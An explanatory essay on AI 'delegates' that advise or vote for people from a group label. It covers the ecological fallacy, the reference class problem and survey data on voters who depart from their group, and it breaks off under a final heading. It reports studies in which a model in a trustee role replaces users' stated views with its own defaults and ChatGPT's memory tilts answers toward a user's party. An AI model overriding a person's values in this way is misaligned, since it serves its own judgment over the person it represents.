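# When AI infers a person's values from a group label: harm to people who do not fit the group

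## From a group label to a recommendation

An AI system that advises a person on how to vote needs some account of her values. Few people have written one down, but most can give a group label (a word for a party, ideology, faith or demographic group), such as "conservative", "Catholic" or "trade unionist". The label is useful because people who share one tend to agree on many political questions. They do not agree on all of them, so a person who rejects some of her group's usual views may get advice that suits the group but not her.

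The same problem arises when the system acts instead of advising. An AI delegate is a system that recommends or makes decisions for a person based on the values it attributes to her. It might mark up a sample ballot for her to copy, or vote her shares at a company's annual meeting.

Marta, an invented voter, tells her AI delegate only that she is a conservative Catholic and asks for advice on ten ballot measures (proposals that voters accept or reject directly). She opposes abortion and the death penalty, and she wants a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants and higher taxes on the rich, but she mentions none of this. Four of the measures concern these views: a restriction on abortion, a repeal of the death penalty, a resolution urging Congress to open a path to citizenship, and a higher top income tax rate. The other six deal with matters such as water bonds and court procedure.

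Ten measures is an ordinary number for a California ballot. Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, notes in Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* that the state's November 2024 ballot had ten statewide propositions and came with a 128-page official guide. The 2026 ballot had 14, according to Marketplace's *Using generative AI for election-related research* (2026).

### The steps in between

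The process starts with a group label, which the person may not have supplied. Chatbots such as ChatGPT keep a memory of earlier conversations and use it in later answers. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026) describes a study that Princeton researchers ran in the last days before the US midterm elections of November 2026. They had 160 ChatGPT users in five states send the same political questions through their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The researchers never told ChatGPT which party a participant favoured, but with memory on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party. Two AI models scored the slant without being told which answers had used memory.

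That shift is small on the seven-point scale the two models used to score each answer. Memory moved the answer at least a point toward the user's party in 19% of comparisons and at least a point away from it in 14%. When the team repeated the exercise a week after the election, the shift was 0.08 and no longer statistically clear, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026). Still, the first result suggests that a chatbot can act on a user's politics even when her question gives no sign of them.

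Marta states her label, so her delegate does not have to infer it, but she has not given her position on any of the measures. Unless the delegate asks her, it has to estimate her positions from the group base rate, the share of a group's members who hold a given view. If *g* is the label and *p*ⱼ(*g*) is the system's estimate of the share of people with that label who would vote yes on measure *j*, the simplest delegate recommends yes whenever *p*ⱼ(*g*) is above one half.

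That rule uses nothing specific to Marta, so everyone who types the same two words gets the same slate of recommendations, out of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 slates that ten yes-or-no measures allow. A language model does not carry out this calculation explicitly, and its answers vary somewhat from run to run. But if the label is the only information it has about her, it cannot tailor its answer to her any further. Treating the majority view of a group as the view of each member is a loose form of what statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

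Suppose the delegate assumes Marta holds the positions usual among American conservatives. It recommends the restriction on abortion, which she wants. It also recommends against the repeal of the death penalty, the resolution on citizenship and the tax. These three recommendations are misfits because they follow the group's usual view where hers differs. The word "Catholic" might prevent the misfit on the death penalty, which the Church opposes, but only if the system gives that half of the label more weight than the other.

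Most of her views drop out at this step, and no later step restores them unless she intervenes. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, did intervene, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). He told ChatGPT that he usually votes Republican, but chooses a Democrat or a third party over a Republican from the Make America Great Again movement. This description was much more specific than a party label, but it left out immigration, on which he leans left, and he had to raise the subject himself while comparing the Senate candidates. ChatGPT told him that the Democrat in the race had published little on immigration, and that it had avoided "assigning her generic Democratic positions without evidence". ChatGPT declined to infer a candidate's positions from her party, but a delegate makes that same inference about a voter who tells it only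 her party.

A delegate could know Marta's positions on all four issues and still choose the wrong candidate for her, because it also needs to know how much each issue matters to her. Ballot measures require little of this weighing, since a voter can decide each one separately, but a vote for a candidate covers many issues at once. Suppose one candidate shares Marta's opposition to abortion but disagrees with her on the other three issues, and the opponent holds the reverse positions. If all four issues matter equally to her, the opponent is the better choice because they agree on three of the four, but if abortion matters more to her than the other three together, the first candidate is better.

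When a voter gives no priorities, the system has to supply some. Tapan Parikh of Cornell University and his research studio asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7, to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races, and told them nothing about the voter. The OpenAI model more often searched for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok more often searched for immigration, taxes, crime and energy, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The two agreed on a candidate in fewer than 10% of races, and different sources may explain part of the disagreement. Parikh used the developers' interface and a prompt that demanded an answer, whereas the consumer apps declined the same direct question.

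At the end, Marta receives a list of yes and no recommendations, perhaps with reasons. Unless the system marks which positions she gave and which it supplied, she has to work that out herself. She will probably notice if the advice on the death penalty conflicts with her view, because she knows what she thinks about it. She is less likely to notice a conflict on a court procedure measure whose effect on capital cases appears only in the full text, which she asked for help to avoid reading.

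An AI can give bad advice without relying on a group label. In Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), a reporter who had covered campaign finance for years recounts that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, summed up a California measure as giving candidates more funding choices, when he thought it was about the influence of big money. That kind of mistake can mislead any voter who asks, whereas an AI that guesses a voter's positions from a group label misleads only those who differ from their group.

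### How real the practice is

Hall built an AI delegate for himself. Working with Claude Opus 4.5, he wrote an overview of his political philosophy for corporate governance: he prefers transparency, distrusts concentrated power and dislikes proposals that substitute ideology for evidence. He then gave the delegate a shareholder proposal asking Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The delegate recommended voting no, for reasons that Hall recognised as his own. A written philosophy holds far more information than a group label, but the preferences he lists do not mention human rights, so the model still had to infer his view of the proposal from them. Hall was satisfied with the result, but it covers only one proposal and he was the only judge.

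He also had a model imitate Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises large investors on how to vote. With the right instructions, it agreed with the firm on over 90% of 35 real shareholder proposals. Small changes of wording, such as emphasizing "long-term shareholder value" or "stakeholder accountability", noticeably changed that rate. If a phrase can change the model's votes even within a full set of principles, a two-word label presumably leaves even more room for interpretation.

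JPMorgan is reportedly replacing its human advisers on shareholder votes with an AI system called Proxy IQ, which would vote $7 trillion of client assets. Hall, who reports this on Free Systems, adds that the bank has said little about how the system will work. He points out that someone will have to decide which principles it follows. A client who does not share them would be in roughly the same position as Marta. Hall discloses consulting income from Meta, which runs its own chatbot, and from a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. A later post adds a third client, Forum AI. He is well informed about the demand for such tools but not entirely disinterested.

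Estimates of how many Americans ask chatbots about politics depend on what the survey counts. One in five asks ChatGPT about politics, according to a survey by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Hall, which Hall cites without a date in the Free Systems post *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*. That figure includes many questions besides how to vote. The Pew Research Center asked 5,273 adults a narrower question between 12 and 18 October 2026. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that only 8% had used a chatbot for information about that year's elections. Of those, 40% had wanted suggestions on how to vote, which is about 3% of all adults.

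A survey by the National Conference on Citizenship and researchers from the Carter Center counts anyone who used AI for at least one election task, so its figure is much higher, at 40%, up from 28% two weeks earlier. Over the same two weeks, the share who had used chatbots to learn about candidates for Congress or governor rose from 14% to 25%, according to Lebanon24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية*. But in April 2026, 63% of American adults were not comfortable with a chatbot helping them choose a candidate, according to Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026).

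Whether the chatbot then names a candidate seems to depend on how much the user tells it. The Princeton team asked ChatGPT voting questions that gave a single priority, such as the cost of living. Before the election, ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers. Afterwards, when asked whom the user should have voted for, it named a better match in 34 of 616. Yale researchers instead let about 2,500 weekly chatbot users in 35 states talk to the systems in their own way, and about 36% of them sought help choosing a candidate. Once users had shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended someone in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*. The two teams may define a recommendation differently, but a long conversation in which users explain their views is also a different test from one fixed question.

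A political label and one issue can be enough for a chatbot to recommend candidates. Reporters at NPR posed as three New York voters, among them a liberal concerned with abortion rights and a conservative opposed to gun regulation. Four of the five chatbots they tried ended up listing candidates for offices from governor to state assembly, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Real voters seek similar advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a self-described liberal Democrat who wanted to keep a Republican out of the Los Angeles mayor's office got advice from Claude to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass. The Yale researchers did not measure how often such recommendations fit the people who receive them.

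### Delegate and trustee

Political theorists distinguish between a delegate, who votes as the people she represents would vote, and a trustee, who votes as she judges best for them, whatever they think. Edmund Burke defended the trustee in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative who sacrifices his judgment to their opinion betrays them. James Madison gave a reason to be cautious about trustees when he wrote that enlightened statesmen would not always be at the helm. An AI delegate can act in either role, even though its name suggests only the first.

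The choice changes the votes, as Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, show with a hundred fictional American voters. In the delegate role, a language model read a voter's biography and predicted how that person would vote on a policy. In the trustee role, it estimated how well the person would fare after a yes and after a no. One version asked for a score *u*ₜ from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods and added them up with a discount factor α between 0 and 1:

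*U* = *u*₀ + α*u*₁ + α²*u*₂ + … + α⁵*u*₅

The trustee votes yes if *U* is higher for yes than for no. With α close to 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present.

On contested issues such as immigration and the minimum wage, the trustee role moved votes towards the answers the model gave when it had no voter profile. Those default answers leaned liberal. Votes for Republican profiles matched the default 19% of the time in the delegate role and nearly 62% in the trustee role with the long term weighted heavily. For Democratic profiles, the match fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. The trustee role can be useful on questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination, where it raised agreement with the experts from 68% to 87% for Republican profiles. But GPT-4o, now an old model, wrote the voter biographies, so there were no real voters to judge which votes served them better.

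A model acting as a trustee can replace Marta's views with its own. On immigration, this might accidentally lead to the vote she wants. A delegate is probably safer for someone who has set out her positions, but Marta has not, so hers can rely only on its picture of conservative Catholics.

Hall's first principle for an AI voting adviser, on Free Systems, is to take the user's values "as declared, not inferred". That would stop a system from overriding anything Marta had said, but it gives less guidance on what she left out. If she has said nothing relevant to a measure, the system can ask her, decline to advise on it, or infer her values, but only inferring gives her ten answers straight away.

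## The ecological fallacy and what a group average says about one person

Marta's delegate recommends whatever most people with her label would choose. People often call this an ecological fallacy, but the term originally described the narrower mistake of inferring how two traits are related among individuals from how they are related across groups. That inference can get even the direction of the relationship wrong. Guessing that someone shares their group's majority view is less risky, and sometimes the best guess available.

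### Robinson's study of immigrants and illiteracy

Early voting researchers often had data on places but not on individuals. They might know each precinct's vote and its share of immigrants, for example, but not how any immigrant had voted. So they drew conclusions about individuals by comparing places. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), Robinson lists more than a dozen studies that did this, several of them about elections, and uses the 1930 US census to show how wrong such conclusions can be.

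W. S. Robinson measured how being foreign-born was related to being illiterate, both across states and among individuals. Across states, the share of immigrants and the share of illiterate people had a correlation of −0.53, on a scale from −1 to +1, so states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Among individuals, the correlation was +0.12, which means immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate than other people.

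The positive figure means that immigrants were less literate than people born in the United States, though some later summaries of the study have this backwards. Among people aged ten and over in Robinson's table, 1.3 million of the 13.2 million immigrants (9.9%) were illiterate, compared with 2.6 million of the 84.1 million native-born (3.1%). Anyone who had only the state figures would have concluded that immigrants were more literate.

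In 2011, the sociologist Manfred te Grotenhuis and two colleagues found that Robinson had used some wrong state figures. They corrected his state-level correlation from −0.53 to −0.46, which is still negative, while the correlation among individuals is positive. Starmans (2018), in *Expeditie Robinson*, calls the errors small and thinks they don't diminish the article's importance.

Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer trace the idea to a 1939 article by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike, which predates Robinson's work, and the phrase "ecological fallacy" to Hanan Selvin in 1958. Gelman (2011) quotes their short history in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics*. "Ecological" here refers to figures for areas, not to nature.

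### How the sign can flip

Immigrants tended to settle in states where more of the native-born population could read. R-bloggers' *Open data and ecological fallacy* prints part of a 1930 data file that separates immigrants from natives within each state. In California, immigrants made up 18% of the population, and 5.7% of them were illiterate, against 0.3% of natives. In New Mexico, immigrants made up only 3%, and 7.7% of natives were illiterate. California therefore had much less illiteracy overall, even though it had a larger share of immigrants and they were about twenty times as likely to be illiterate as its natives. The difference between the two states comes almost entirely from literacy among natives.

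Totals for a place do not show which people have both of two characteristics. *Regression in Voting Research*, a teaching page, illustrates this with three hypothetical communities. In the first, 25% of voters earn over $50,000 and 25% vote Republican. Both figures are 50% in the second community and 75% in the third. The correlation between high income and Republican voting is a perfect 1.00 across the communities, but it could be −0.33 among individual voters.

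To see how, take 100 voters from each community. Suppose that none of the high earners in the first two communities vote Republican, and that 50 of the 75 high earners in the third do. Across all three communities, 50 of the 150 high earners then vote Republican, compared with 100 of the 150 other voters. High earners are half as likely as everyone else to vote Republican, even though the richer communities are more Republican.

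Robinson gave an exact formula for the relation between the correlations. Let *E* be the correlation between places, *W* the average correlation among people who live in the same place, and *r* the correlation among all individuals. Let *a* and *b* measure, from 0 to 1, how strongly each of the two characteristics clusters by place. His formula can then take this form:

*r* = *ab* × *E* + √(1 − *a*²) × √(1 − *b*²) × *W*

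Every state has both immigrants and natives, and both literate and illiterate people, so *a* and *b* are usually small. If both were 0.2, for instance, the formula would become *r* = 0.04*E* + 0.96*W*. The correlation between states would then have very little effect on *r*, and a *W* of about 0.145 would produce Robinson's +0.12 despite an *E* of −0.53.

The correlation across places also depends on where the boundaries are. When Robinson grouped the same people by the Census Bureau's nine large divisions instead of the 48 states, the correlation between the share of immigrants and the illiteracy rate went from −0.53 to −0.62.

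### When figures for places do reveal individuals

Robinson concluded that researchers should not use correlations between places as substitutes for correlations between individuals. Few researchers now fully agree. American courts, for example, regularly hear experts estimate how racial groups vote from precinct results, because individual votes are secret.

*The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) sets out when such estimates work. In the simplest case, a group's average support for a candidate must not vary with the group's share of the local population or with the size of that population. If white voters support a candidate equally in heavily white counties and in mixed counties, and the same holds for Black voters, a researcher can estimate each group's support from county totals. If support varies, the researcher has to adjust for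 whatever explains the variation.

The condition failed in the 1968 presidential election. In a survey, only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states reported voting for the segregationist candidate George Wallace. Yet in North Carolina he did better in counties with more Black residents, which could be misread as Black support. His supporters were white, and white voters in North Carolina backed him more strongly where more Black people lived. In neighbouring South Carolina, he did worse in counties with more Black residents.

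No one could have discovered this from the county totals alone. Gnaldi, Tomaselli and Forcina (2015), in *Ecological fallacy and covariates*, show that a researcher with only group figures cannot test whether the condition holds, because the errors from the standard regression look harmless either way. They had individual turnout records for a 2012 primary in Palermo, so they could compare the estimates from three methods with actual turnout. All three methods gave substantially wrong estimates of how turnout varied with age and sex.

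Kuriwaki and McCartan ran similar checks on American data. The methods they tested tended to overestimate how far racial groups differ in their voting and to underestimate how many people split their ticket. Both errors make voters look more typical of their group or party than they are. If a delegate took its group base rates from estimates like these, it would overestimate how uniform conservatives or Catholics are before it inferred anything about Marta.

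### Four inferences with one name

Many writers use "ecological fallacy" more loosely than Robinson's case warrants. One definition says the fallacy is wrongly assuming that the members of a group have the characteristics of the group as a whole. Gnaldi and colleagues call this definition "too vague to be meaningful". *Appendix F*, from a social science textbook, uses the term both for the mistake Robinson identified and for inferring that Sally likes Star Wars because most people do. The term covers at least four inferences, which go wrong for different reasons.

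The mistake Robinson described is inferring a correlation between individuals from a correlation between groups. Suppose states with more Catholics vote more heavily to abolish the death penalty. It does not follow that Catholics are more likely than other people to favour abolition, because the additional votes might come from their non-Catholic neighbours.

The fallacy of division is the assumption that what is true of a whole is true of each of its parts. A trade union can endorse a candidate whom a third of its members dislike. The Catholic Church opposes the death penalty, but we can't tell from its institutional position how many Catholics agree. Marta agrees, but another Catholic might not, and an AI delegate that inferred both their views from the Church's teaching would be right about Marta by luck.

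Inferring a probability from a base rate, by contrast, can be sound. If 75% of conservatives oppose repealing the death penalty, and the delegate's only relevant information about Marta is that she is a conservative, it is reasonable to put the probability that she opposes repeal at 75%, provided she does not come from an unusual part of the group. That condition could easily fail. People who ask an AI how to vote may well be less settled in their group's views than people who see no need to ask, in which case a survey of all conservatives would give too high a figure.

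The last inference turns the probability into a flat statement that Marta opposes repeal. The data don't justify ignoring the 25% chance that she doesn't. Such a statement is false for one conservative in four, including Marta.

A delegate that works from survey shares infers a probability from a base rate, which may be reasonable, but it often then wrongly states the likely view as a fact about the person. It can recommend a vote without claiming certainty, because a ballot measure offers only yes, no or a blank, and a person can sensibly choose "no" while she is only 75% sure. The delegate makes this mistake if it tells Marta that, as a conservative, she will want to keep the death penalty, or if it stores its guess and later treats it as something she told it.

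Delegates probably commit the fallacy of division too. A language model learns partly from party platforms, church documents and campaign material, which state official positions more often than they report how many members share them. When the model attributes a position to conservatives, a user cannot easily tell whether the position comes from surveys of conservatives or from what conservative organisations publish. The mistake Robinson described is probably rarer, because it requires figures about places.

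His census table also shows that a correlation between individuals can mislead us about any one of them. Immigrants were three times as likely as natives to be illiterate, yet 90% of them could read, so the best guess about any one immigrant was that he could read. Similarly, a view can be more common among conservatives than among other voters even though most conservatives reject it. If 40% of conservatives and 10% of other voters favoured some measure, it would seem typically conservative, but a delegate that recommended it to every conservative would be wrong about 60% of them.

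### Which group to use

Even the sound inference has to start from a group, and Marta belongs to many. She is a conservative, a Catholic and a woman, and she can also be grouped by age, job and home state. The share of people who oppose repealing the death penalty probably differs between these groups, so the probability that she opposes repeal seems to depend on which group the delegate picks.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek writes in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that it arises whenever the probability of something depends on how we classify it. He argues that versions of it affect both the account that defines a probability as a frequency within some class and its main rivals, including the account that defines a probability as a person's degree of belief. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023)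 makes a related point. Even if we treat a delegate's 75% as a degree of belief about Marta instead of a fact about conservatives, we still need a reason for basing it on conservatives and not on Catholics.

One answer, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest group for which reliable figures exist. For Marta, that would be conservative Catholics. But we may learn almost nothing about people who belong to both groups from the figures for each group alone. Suppose a town has 200 conservatives, of whom 150 oppose repeal, and 100 Catholics, of whom 50 oppose it, and that 40 people are both conservative and Catholic. All 40 could oppose repeal, or none of them could, because the 160 other conservatives and the 60 other Catholics are enough to supply all the opponents. Robinson found the same problem in his census tables, where the totals do not determine the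 numbers in the individual cells.

So the delegate needs a survey of conservative Catholics themselves, but surveys have fewer respondents from narrower groups. A poll of a thousand adults might include a few dozen conservative Catholics, a handful who are women of Marta's age, and none who also share her job and state. The narrowest group contains only Marta, and its base rate is her own view, which is what the delegate was trying to find out.

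*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that making many predictions at once helps mitigate the problem, and that statistical tools can reduce it efficiently across all of them. This gives a delegate with millions of users an advantage over a single forecaster, but the tools cannot solve the problem for one person. A delegate might check that of all the users to whom it assigns a 75% probability of holding a view, about 75% do hold it. A delegate that knows only which users are conservative can pass that test, and so can one that also knows which are Catholic. The two might still give Marta very different probabilities. The second is more useful to her because it uses more information, although neither is wrong about its users as a whole.

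### Ten issues in figures

Even a good base rate leaves out much about individual members. Suppose that 75% of a group hold the usual view on each of ten issues, and that a member's view on one issue has no bearing on her views on the others. Only 5.6% of members (0.75¹⁰) would hold all ten usual views. The average member would depart from the group on 2.5 issues, and 47% of members would depart on three or more. By this standard Marta, who departs from her group on three ballot issues that matter to her, is an ordinary member.

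Real political views do tend to go together, so the 5.6% is probably too low. If every member held either all ten views or none, 75% would hold all ten. The average number of departures would still be 2.5 per member, because it depends only on the share who hold each view. How closely the views go together affects whether many members have a few departures each or a few members have many.

A delegate that always recommends the group's usual view ignores real disagreement within the group and is wrong 25% of the time. It still gives better advice than a delegate that reproduces the group's variety by drawing each answer at random, so that three users in four get the usual view and one in four gets the other.

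This happens because the draw has no connection to the person. The delegate draws the unusual view a quarter of the time, and three quarters of the people who get it hold the usual one, which produces errors in 18.75% of cases. It draws the usual view the rest of the time, and a quarter of the people who get it hold the unusual one, which adds another 18.75%. The total error rate is 37.5%, compared with 25% for the delegate that ignores the disagreement.

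More generally, if a share *p* of the group holds the usual view, always recommending that view produces errors at a rate of 1 − *p*, while drawing a view at random from the group produces errors at a rate of 2*p*(1 − *p*). The random draw makes more errors whenever *p* is between one half and one, and its error rate approaches double the other as *p* approaches one.

| Share who hold each usual view | Members who hold all ten | Errors in ten, always recommending the usual view | Errors in ten, drawing at random |
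|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.3% | 4.5 | 4.95 |
| 75% | 5.6% | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 0.5 | 0.95 |

A common criticism of language models is that they flatten groups by showing less variety than the members really have. The criticism is serious when the goal is to simulate an opinion poll, and the random draw is the better method for that. Across a million members, it returns the group's true split of 75 to 25, whereas always choosing the majority view returns 100 to 0. But Marta did not ask for a realistic sample of conservatives. If the delegate gave her the views of a randomly chosen heterodox member, that member would usually depart from the majority on different questions than she does. When 75% of members hold the majority view on each question, the random method gets all ten of a member's views right only 0.9% of the time.

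When the delegate knows only a person's group label, its most accurate single guess is the list of the group's majority views, even if no member holds all of them. For example, a group might have three equal wings, in which the first rejects the usual view on immigration, the second on taxes and the third on the death penalty. Two thirds of the members hold each usual view, but no member holds all three, so the list is wrong about every member on exactly one issue. If the delegate instead guessed the actual views of one wing, it would be right about that wing but wrong about everyone else on two issues, an average of 1.33 errors per member.

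### Whether any fallacy is left

If the majority view is the most accurate guess, one could argue that the delegate did nothing wrong. It had to answer from a label and a base rate, and no other rule would have made fewer errors on average. A doctor who knows only a patient's age estimates her risk of heart disease in the same way, and people don't call that a fallacy.

Much of this is right. Someone who must answer yes or no, and has only an accurate base rate to go on, does not reason badly by choosing the majority view. Marta's three misfits do not disprove this, just as a losing bet does not prove that the odds were wrong.

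But the argument holds only if the base rate is accurate. The delegate may have taken its figure from official platforms, from precinct totals, or from what distinguishes a group rather than what most of its members think. It would then be repeating the older fallacies at an earlier step, where the user cannot see them. The argument also holds only if the label is all the delegate could know, and the delegate can usually ask a question. The doctor would be at fault if she could order a cheap blood test but prescribed on the basis of age instead. Choosing not to ask is not a logical error, but the arithmetic behind the best guess does not justify it. That arithmetic also counts every error equally, although some issues matter more to Marta than others.

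Turning a probability into a flat statement is a mistake even when the base rate is accurate. Suppose the delegate correctly estimates that 95% of conservatives oppose one measure and 55% oppose another. It tells Marta "no" on both. She could safely accept the first answer unless she knows she differs from most conservatives on that subject, but the second is little better than a coin toss. If the delegate reported both figures, she would know to read the second measure herself.

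## Heterodox members, cross-pressured voters and intersecting identities

The base rates in Marta's example are invented, so they cannot be used to estimate how many real people a delegate would misjudge. That number depends on how many people do not fit their labels, which can happen in more than one way. A heterodox member belongs to a group but rejects one or more of its usual views. A cross-pressured voter has views or memberships that pull towards opposing parties. A person with an intersectional identity belongs to a combination of groups, and adding up the figures for each group misrepresents the people who belong to all of them.

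The same person can be a heterodox member of a group, a cross-pressured voter and someone with intersecting identities, but the remedies differ. Even the best survey of conservatives can't show whether Marta is heterodox, so an AI delegate has to learn something about her. If she is cross-pressured, it also needs to know her priorities. If the difficulty is her combination of identities, a better survey of people who share it might be enough.

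### Telling the three apart

Whether someone is heterodox depends on the group. Marta disagrees with most conservatives on the death penalty, citizenship and taxes, but she is fairly orthodox by the standard of Catholic teaching. The Church opposes abortion and the death penalty, and the American bishops support a path to citizenship, though Church teaching doesn't specify tax rates. Lay Catholics often disagree with their Church, so her views may be closer to its teaching than to theirs.

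A heterodox member of a group is not always cross-pressured. For example, a conservative might want to abolish the minimum wage when most conservatives would keep it. She disagrees with most of her group, but her view puts her further from the Democrats.

A person can also be cross-pressured without being heterodox. For example, a trade unionist who is an evangelical Christian might agree with most trade unionists about wages and with most evangelicals about abortion, while neither group has a usual view on the other's subject. She is orthodox in both groups, but her union membership pulls her towards the Democrats and her religion pulls her towards the Republicans.

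An intersectional identity depends more on which groups a person belongs to than on her own opinions. She might agree with nearly everyone who shares her combination of memberships and always vote for the same party, yet still get bad advice because the delegate averaged the figures for two larger groups.

### How many members depart from the usual views

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, mainly test how well language models write as people with unusual combinations of views. To show that such people are common, they analysed the Pew Research Center's Political Typology survey and found that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

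This test misses a lot of disagreement. It covers only the ten beliefs that most clearly mark the other side, so a conservative could reject the usual conservative view on dozens of other questions without being counted. But holding just one of the ten beliefs is enough to be counted. If the beliefs were unrelated, 5.7% support for each among the opposing side would produce the 44.5% total. Beliefs tend to go together, so the true share for each is probably higher. Even so, a delegate could be right about most of these beliefs individually and still be wrong about at least one for nearly half its users.

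Liu and colleagues also define a profile as incongruous when one trait makes another less likely. Their example is a liberal who supports more military spending. Being incongruous differs slightly from being heterodox, because most conservatives can hold a view that is still less common among them than among other people.

*Moderates* (Fowler, Hill and colleagues, 2023) shows the difference with figures from a large academic survey, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study. It divides respondents whose answers fitted a single left-right scale into a liberal, a middle and a conservative third. It also identifies a group with idiosyncratic views, whose answers seemed considered but did not fit the scale. The table covers seven of the 14 questions from 2016 to 2018 and gives the share of each group who took the conservative position on each.

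| Conservative position | Conservative third | Liberal third | Idiosyncratic group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw from the Paris climate agreement | 97% | 1% | 35% |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 94% | 4% | 57% |
| Ban late-term abortion | 89% | 31% | 85% |
| Oppose a higher minimum wage | 74% | 4% | 19% |
| Oppose same-sex marriage | 70% | 5% | 55% |
| Make abortion illegal | 27% | 2% | 35% |
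| Oppose body cameras for police | 24% | 7% | 7% |

In the conservative third, 76% supported body cameras for police. Support was higher among liberals, so a conservative who wants the cameras has an incongruous profile even though she agrees with most conservatives. Conservatives were far more likely than liberals to want abortion made illegal, but 73% of the conservative third did not want this, so a conservative who fits the expected profile on abortion disagrees with most of the group.

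The shares imply that the average person in the conservative third disagreed with that third's majority on 2.3 of the 14 questions. Fowler and his co-authors formed the third from people whose answers already looked conservative, so Americans who merely call themselves conservative probably disagree with the majority more often.

People are bad at estimating such shares. Ahler and Sood (2017), in *The Parties in our Heads*, asked 1,000 Americans what percentage of each party's supporters belonged to groups that people associate with that party. On average, respondents thought that 31.7% of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual (the true figure was 6.3%) and that 38.2% of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year (the true figure was 2.2%).

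Averaged over the eight groups in the survey, respondents' estimates were 342% too high. More than half of that comes from overestimating the share of Republicans who are rich, and without that estimate the average falls to about 157%. Respondents overestimated the share of evangelicals among Republicans by only about a fifth, but their errors were large for most of the groups. They also made errors about their own party, though smaller ones.

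Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood trace the errors to the way people picture a group. A trait comes to mind easily when it is much more common inside the group than outside it, that is, when the ratio Pr(trait | group) / Pr(trait | not in the group) is high. But that ratio doesn't measure how common the trait is within the group.

The survey covers who belongs to a party rather than what its members think, so it is only indirect evidence about their views. But respondents who followed political news most closely made larger errors on seven of the eight groups. This is worrying for a delegate that learns about conservatives from people who write about politics, since those writers may be no better than others at judging what is typical.

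### Voters pulled towards both parties

The idea of cross-pressure became prominent with *The People's Choice* (1944), in which Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet followed voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the 1940 presidential campaign. They looked mainly at group memberships. Richer people and Protestants leaned Republican, while poorer people and Catholics leaned Democratic, so a prosperous Catholic had reasons to vote for either party. Voters in such positions tended to decide late and lose interest in the campaign.

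Later researchers studied conflicting opinions rather than conflicting group memberships. In *The Persuadable Voter* (2008), D. Sunshine Hillygus and Todd Shields studied partisans who disagree with their own party on an issue they care about, and argued that campaigns use these issues to win them over. Marta is cross-pressured in this sense. She may see no conflict among her own views, but she faces one when she has to choose between two parties that each offer part of what she wants.

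Many surveys average each person's answers, which hides people who mix liberal and conservative views. Broockman (2015), in *Public Opinion and Political Representation*, describes a voter who wants open borders and a ban on gay people teaching in public schools. Surveys often ask only whether a respondent takes the liberal or conservative side of each issue. This voter gives one liberal and one conservative answer, so she scores as a moderate, although both of her positions are extreme.

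David Broockman also gives an example with five voters and five issues. Each voter takes the liberal side on three issues and the conservative side on two, so all five have the same score, but no two agree on every issue. On each issue, three of the five voters take the liberal side. A delegate that knew only that a user was "moderate", and recommended whatever most moderates want, would give all five an entirely liberal slate, which would be wrong for each of them on two issues.

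It is hard to say how many voters are left-wing on economics and conservative on culture, the combination closest to Marta's. Fowler's team classed 20.7% of their 285,485 respondents, surveyed between 2010 and 2018, as idiosyncratic, and suggested that many of them might have that combination. Some of the group's answers in the table fit it: 81% favoured a higher minimum wage, 85% favoured a ban on late-term abortion and 55% opposed same-sex marriage. But 57% wanted to repeal the Affordable Care Act, which is not a left-wing position on economics.

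The size of the group also varies between surveys, from 32.3% in 2015 to 13.5% in 2017. Voters probably did not change that much in two years. The surveys asked different questions, and the group's membership seems to depend heavily on which questions are asked, so the 20.7% is a poor guide to how many voters have any particular mixture of views.

The evidence on how such people vote is somewhat firmer. In the 2016 survey, people at either end of the left-right scale participated most in politics and were the least likely to change parties. Of the respondents who switched parties between the 2012 and 2016 presidential elections, 65% were on the scale, mostly near its middle, and 32% were idiosyncratic. Idiosyncratic respondents made up only 23.5% of the 2016 sample, so switching was somewhat more common among them than in the sample as a whole.

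The middle third and the idiosyncratic group also responded more to candidates' experience. Fowler and his co-authors found that support for Democratic candidates for the House of Representatives was higher when only the Democrat had held elected office than when only the Republican had. The difference was 7 to 8 percentage points larger in these two groups than among liberals. Voters who respond to facts about a candidate may also respond more than committed partisans do to a chatbot's recommendation, though the survey did not test that.

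### Whether mixed answers are convictions

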